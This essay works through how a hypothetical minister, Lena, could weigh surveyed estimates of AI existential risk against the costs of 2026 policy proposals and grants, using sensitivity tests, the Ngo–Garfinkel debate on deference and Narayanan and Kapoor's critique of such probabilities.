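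The survey of AI researchers is easier to defend. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and about 15% of the people contacted took part. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. So the figure didn't come from worried activists. But it is less impressive as expert judgment, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else.

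Lena can't count on debate to settle the matter soon. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together, they stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. One of the most informative short-term questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. Their forecasts of AI doing severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years were closer, at 40% and 30%, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

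### A sensitivity test

Lena may not need to know which figure is right. She can run a sensitivity test, which shows how far an estimate can move before the decision changes. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and some measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure would then prevent 50 units of expected harm at her impression of 50%, and 14 units at her deferring credence of 14%.

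If the measure costs 2 units, it is worthwhile at any credence above 2% under the threshold formula. Both of Lena's credences and the researchers' own 5% exceed that. If it costs 30 units, it is worthwhile only above 30%. On her independent impression of 50%, the expected benefit exceeds the cost by 20 units, but on her deferring credence of 14%, it falls short by 16. The two credences lead to different decisions only for measures that cost between 14 and 50 units, so she can decide on any measure outside that range without settling how much to defer.

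Inside the range, she can work out how much weight she would have to give her own view to support the measure. At a cost of 30, she would need to give it more than 55%, leaving less than 45% for thousands of researchers. That is hard to defend, so she should oppose the measure. At a cost of 10, just over 11% would be enough, but the choice of pooling rule matters. Linear averaging puts her at 14% and averaging log-odds puts her at about 9%, on opposite sides of the threshold.

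She should test her other assumptions too. If the measure costing 30 units removed three-tenths of the risk instead of one-tenth, the threshold would fall to 10% and the measure would be worthwhile on either credence. If it removed only 3%, it would break even only if the catastrophe were certain. Few people could estimate the effect of a new AI law to within a factor of 3.6, which is about how much her two credences differ.

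### Three proposals from 2026

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The costs and effects below are illustrations, chosen to show what each decision depends on.

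Suppose outside testing costs 1 unit and removes 5% of the risk. Testing is then worth doing if the risk is above 2%, so Lena should support it whichever group she defers to. Testing could also prevent smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. If testing prevented even a few such events, it might be worth its cost even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

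Opponents would dispute the cost. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. If testing kept smaller rivals out of the market and the true cost was 10 units, the threshold would rise to 20%, and Lena's two credences would lead her to different decisions. Finding out what testing costs a small company would then teach her more than reading another survey about extinction.

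The main drawback of waiting is that it delays the benefits of AI. If a year's delay would lose 20 units of value, 75 days would lose about 4. If the wait removes 5% of the risk, it is worthwhile for credences above about 8%, and both credences are above that. If it removes 2%, the threshold rises to about 21%, and only the higher credence justifies it. How much risk the wait removes depends on what people do with the 75 days. Testers who know what they are looking for might find a dangerous flaw, but if nobody used the time, the wait would only postpone the risk. The wait would also be repeated for each much stronger model, so both its drawbacks and its benefits would add up.

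A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice more, say 150 units in lost medicine and growth. Suppose it would remove 60% of the risk if every country obeyed. The ban would then be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 25%, which is true on Lena's impression of 50% but not on her deferring credence. If only the United States obeyed and the ban removed 10% of the risk, it would do more harm than good even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, so neither credence would justify it.

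Opponents and supporters both have reasons to change these numbers. An article in *Reason* argued that the Act would criminalise today's AI, which would increase the loss from a ban. A supporter could reply that less powerful systems would still deliver most of the medical benefits. If the loss was really 50 units, a ban that everyone obeyed would be worthwhile at credences above about 8%. Getting everyone to obey would be the main difficulty. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

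Lena could defer to researchers about policy as well as risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic, 35% chose something slower than the current speed and 39% something faster. The surveys used different questions and different respondents, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of change. If Lena adopts the researchers' 5% but ignores what they would do about it, she defers to them on only half of the question. They may know about downsides of slowing down that she doesn't, or they may want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

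### A grant

Lena also helps a charity decide how to spend £1 million. Suppose it is choosing between two AI safety projects, one of which would remove twice as much risk as the other. That project is twice as good whether she uses a credence of 50% or 14%, so the gap between her credences makes no difference to the choice.

The gap between Lena's two credences matters if the alternative to the AI project is preventing pandemics. The value of the AI project rises in proportion to the chance of an AI catastrophe. The value of the pandemic project falls as that chance rises, if we assume that preventing a pandemic does lasting good only if AI doesn't destroy humanity anyway. The comparison therefore depends on the odds of an AI catastrophe, which are 1 to 1 at Lena's impression of 50% and about 1 to 6 at her deferring credence of 14%. If the AI project looks half as good as the pandemic project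 at 14%, it looks three times as good at 50%.

A 36-point gap between the two credences can multiply the relative value of a grant by six. That is enough to reverse a close comparison, but an AI project that is 20 times worse than its rival at a credence of 14% would still be the worse choice.

### Combining policies instead of credences

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people shouldn't defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who seems smart and has thought about it for a reasonable time. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this put too much weight on specific credences. If Yudkowsky were 90% confident of his main claims when he should be only 45% confident, he would deserve a very bad score as a forecaster. But a twofold error is small compared with the other uncertainties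 in judging an AI safety grant, and would rarely lead a funder to reject a grant they would otherwise have approved.

Ngo added that most real decisions involve choosing among many options. To choose, someone needs to know which considerations matter and how they are connected, and they can't learn that from an expert's probability. Deference is therefore most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

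One commenter replied that twofold differences are crucial in many of the most important areas of grantmaking, because an action that reduces one grave danger may increase another. In nuclear policy, for example, every strategy has critics who think it could lead to war. Suppose a policy reduces one danger by 3 units and increases another by 2. If the first figure is twice as high as it should be, the policy does more harm than good. Ngo answered that altruistic people working on AI safety should look for something better to do than try to change a variable whose good and bad effects are so nearly equal. That is reasonable advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it is less useful to Lena, because a minister has to decide about a bill even when the arguments are finely balanced.

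Another commenter thought the differences were usually much larger than twofold. Yudkowsky reportedly put the chance of doom at about 99.99%. At that figure, work to prevent human extinction in a pandemic would matter in only one in 10,000 futures, compared with half of them at 50%. Ngo replied that you can't adopt one of Yudkowsky's estimates without the others. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that money spent on AI safety would achieve very little, so a funder who adopted only the first estimate would be following a view that nobody holds.

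Ngo's own estimate of the difference was less convincing. Ngo considered a hypothetical organisation for improving Yudkowsky's health, and assumed its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky's key claims were right, which Ngo thought 10% likely. Giving 30% weight to Yudkowsky's view, with his confidence halved to 45%, would raise that chance to about 20%, so the organisation would be worth only twice as much. The commenter compared this with saying that if you are 70% sure that the supporters of deworming are right and I am 50% sure, we can differ only 1.4-fold about its value. The commenter's objection seems right, because someone could agree with a charity's supporters about every fact and still think another charity 100 times better.

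Ngo then proposed combining policies by working out what you would do under each worldview and looking for a compromise. Worldviews with very different probabilities may still lead to few conflicts over action, since each allows many options and the preferred ones are often compatible. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of perhaps 15 or 20% on the merits, and thought the all-things-considered figure was similar because deferring to Yudkowsky roughly cancelled out deferring to the people who thought he was totally wrong.

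The second commenter accepted the simplest version as reasonable. You choose a panel of people, give each a weight, and divide your resources among the policies they recommend. But the commenter pointed out that the weights still matter. If you cut somebody's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, a fifth of your resources shift to what the others recommend.

Ngo added that the weights should reflect how well a person's past advice would have worked for someone like you, rather than how accurate their predictions were. A futurist might correctly foresee that computing power would drive AI progress but believe that nobody can influence the future, and so have no useful advice to give. Someone who thinks nanotechnology has a 50% chance of arriving within a decade may give the same advice as someone who says 90%. But each person has given little advice that anyone can check, so their track record depends heavily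 on luck.

Using this method, if Lena gives her own view a weight of a fifth, she can direct £200,000 of her charity's money to whatever looks best on her impression of 50% and allocate the other £800,000 according to the other views. Her impression then affects how she spends the money without making her more confident that it is right. But her all-things-considered credence of 14% could justify the same split if the first £200,000 spent on AI safety achieves much more than the next. If it doesn't, she should ask why she is spending money on projects she expects to be worse.

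A law is harder to divide. Ngo suggested that when you can't split resources, you could put each worldview's weight on the areas that matter most under it, then follow the worldview with the most weight in each area. Suppose a worried view has a weight of 0.2 and an unworried one has 0.8. All of the worried view's 0.2 goes to rules for training the most powerful models. Ordinary products matter more under the unworried view, so 0.7 of its weight goes to those and 0.1 to training. The government then regulates a few training runs strictly and leaves most products alone, which may be better by the standards of both views than moderate rules for everything.

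The unworried view could instead spend 0.55 on products and 0.25 on training and win both. Ngo recognised that this kind of bargaining was a problem and hoped people could agree to ignore it. A person weighing several views in her own head can probably do that. A parliament is less likely to ignore it, although in practice parliaments often reach compromises of this sort. Neither method can produce a compromise if the only question is whether to ban superintelligence, because the answer must be yes or no.

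### Whether to use such probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the earth. Neither method works for AI, because there are no past cases to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from. The estimates therefore rest on people's judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers look more precise than they are.

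A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone estimates very small risks accurately, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. Someone who gives a 1% chance to events that happen one time in a million overestimates the risk by a factor of 10,000, but still gets an almost perfect Brier score of about 0.0001 and could win a tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a hunch about extinction isn't such a reason.

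AI Impacts gives two reasons the surveys are useful. First, however inaccurate the individual numbers are, they show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. Second, a government can't avoid guessing, since a decision to leave AI alone also rests on a guess about the danger. Where nobody has a reliable model, the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. But AI Impacts also says that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that they are often a better reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

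This answers the claim that the estimates are worthless, but not the objection to relying on them for an expensive policy. Lena can use a rough estimate to support a measure that is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, because her estimate would have to be seven times too high to change her decision. The estimate is too rough to justify a ban that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 25%, because her deferring credence ranges from 10% to 30% depending on which group she asks.

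Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Outside testing may meet that standard because it could also prevent smaller disasters. A measure that costs 2 units and only reduces the risk of extinction would fail it, although it easily passes Lena's test. Their standard seems too strict for cheap measures, since people buy fire insurance every year without expecting any benefit besides protection against fire. They could reply that insurers know how often houses burn down. Lena doesn't have a figure like that for extinction, so she should be able to explain to the public why she thinks the risk is above 2%, and she would need to say more than that the median respondent said 5%.
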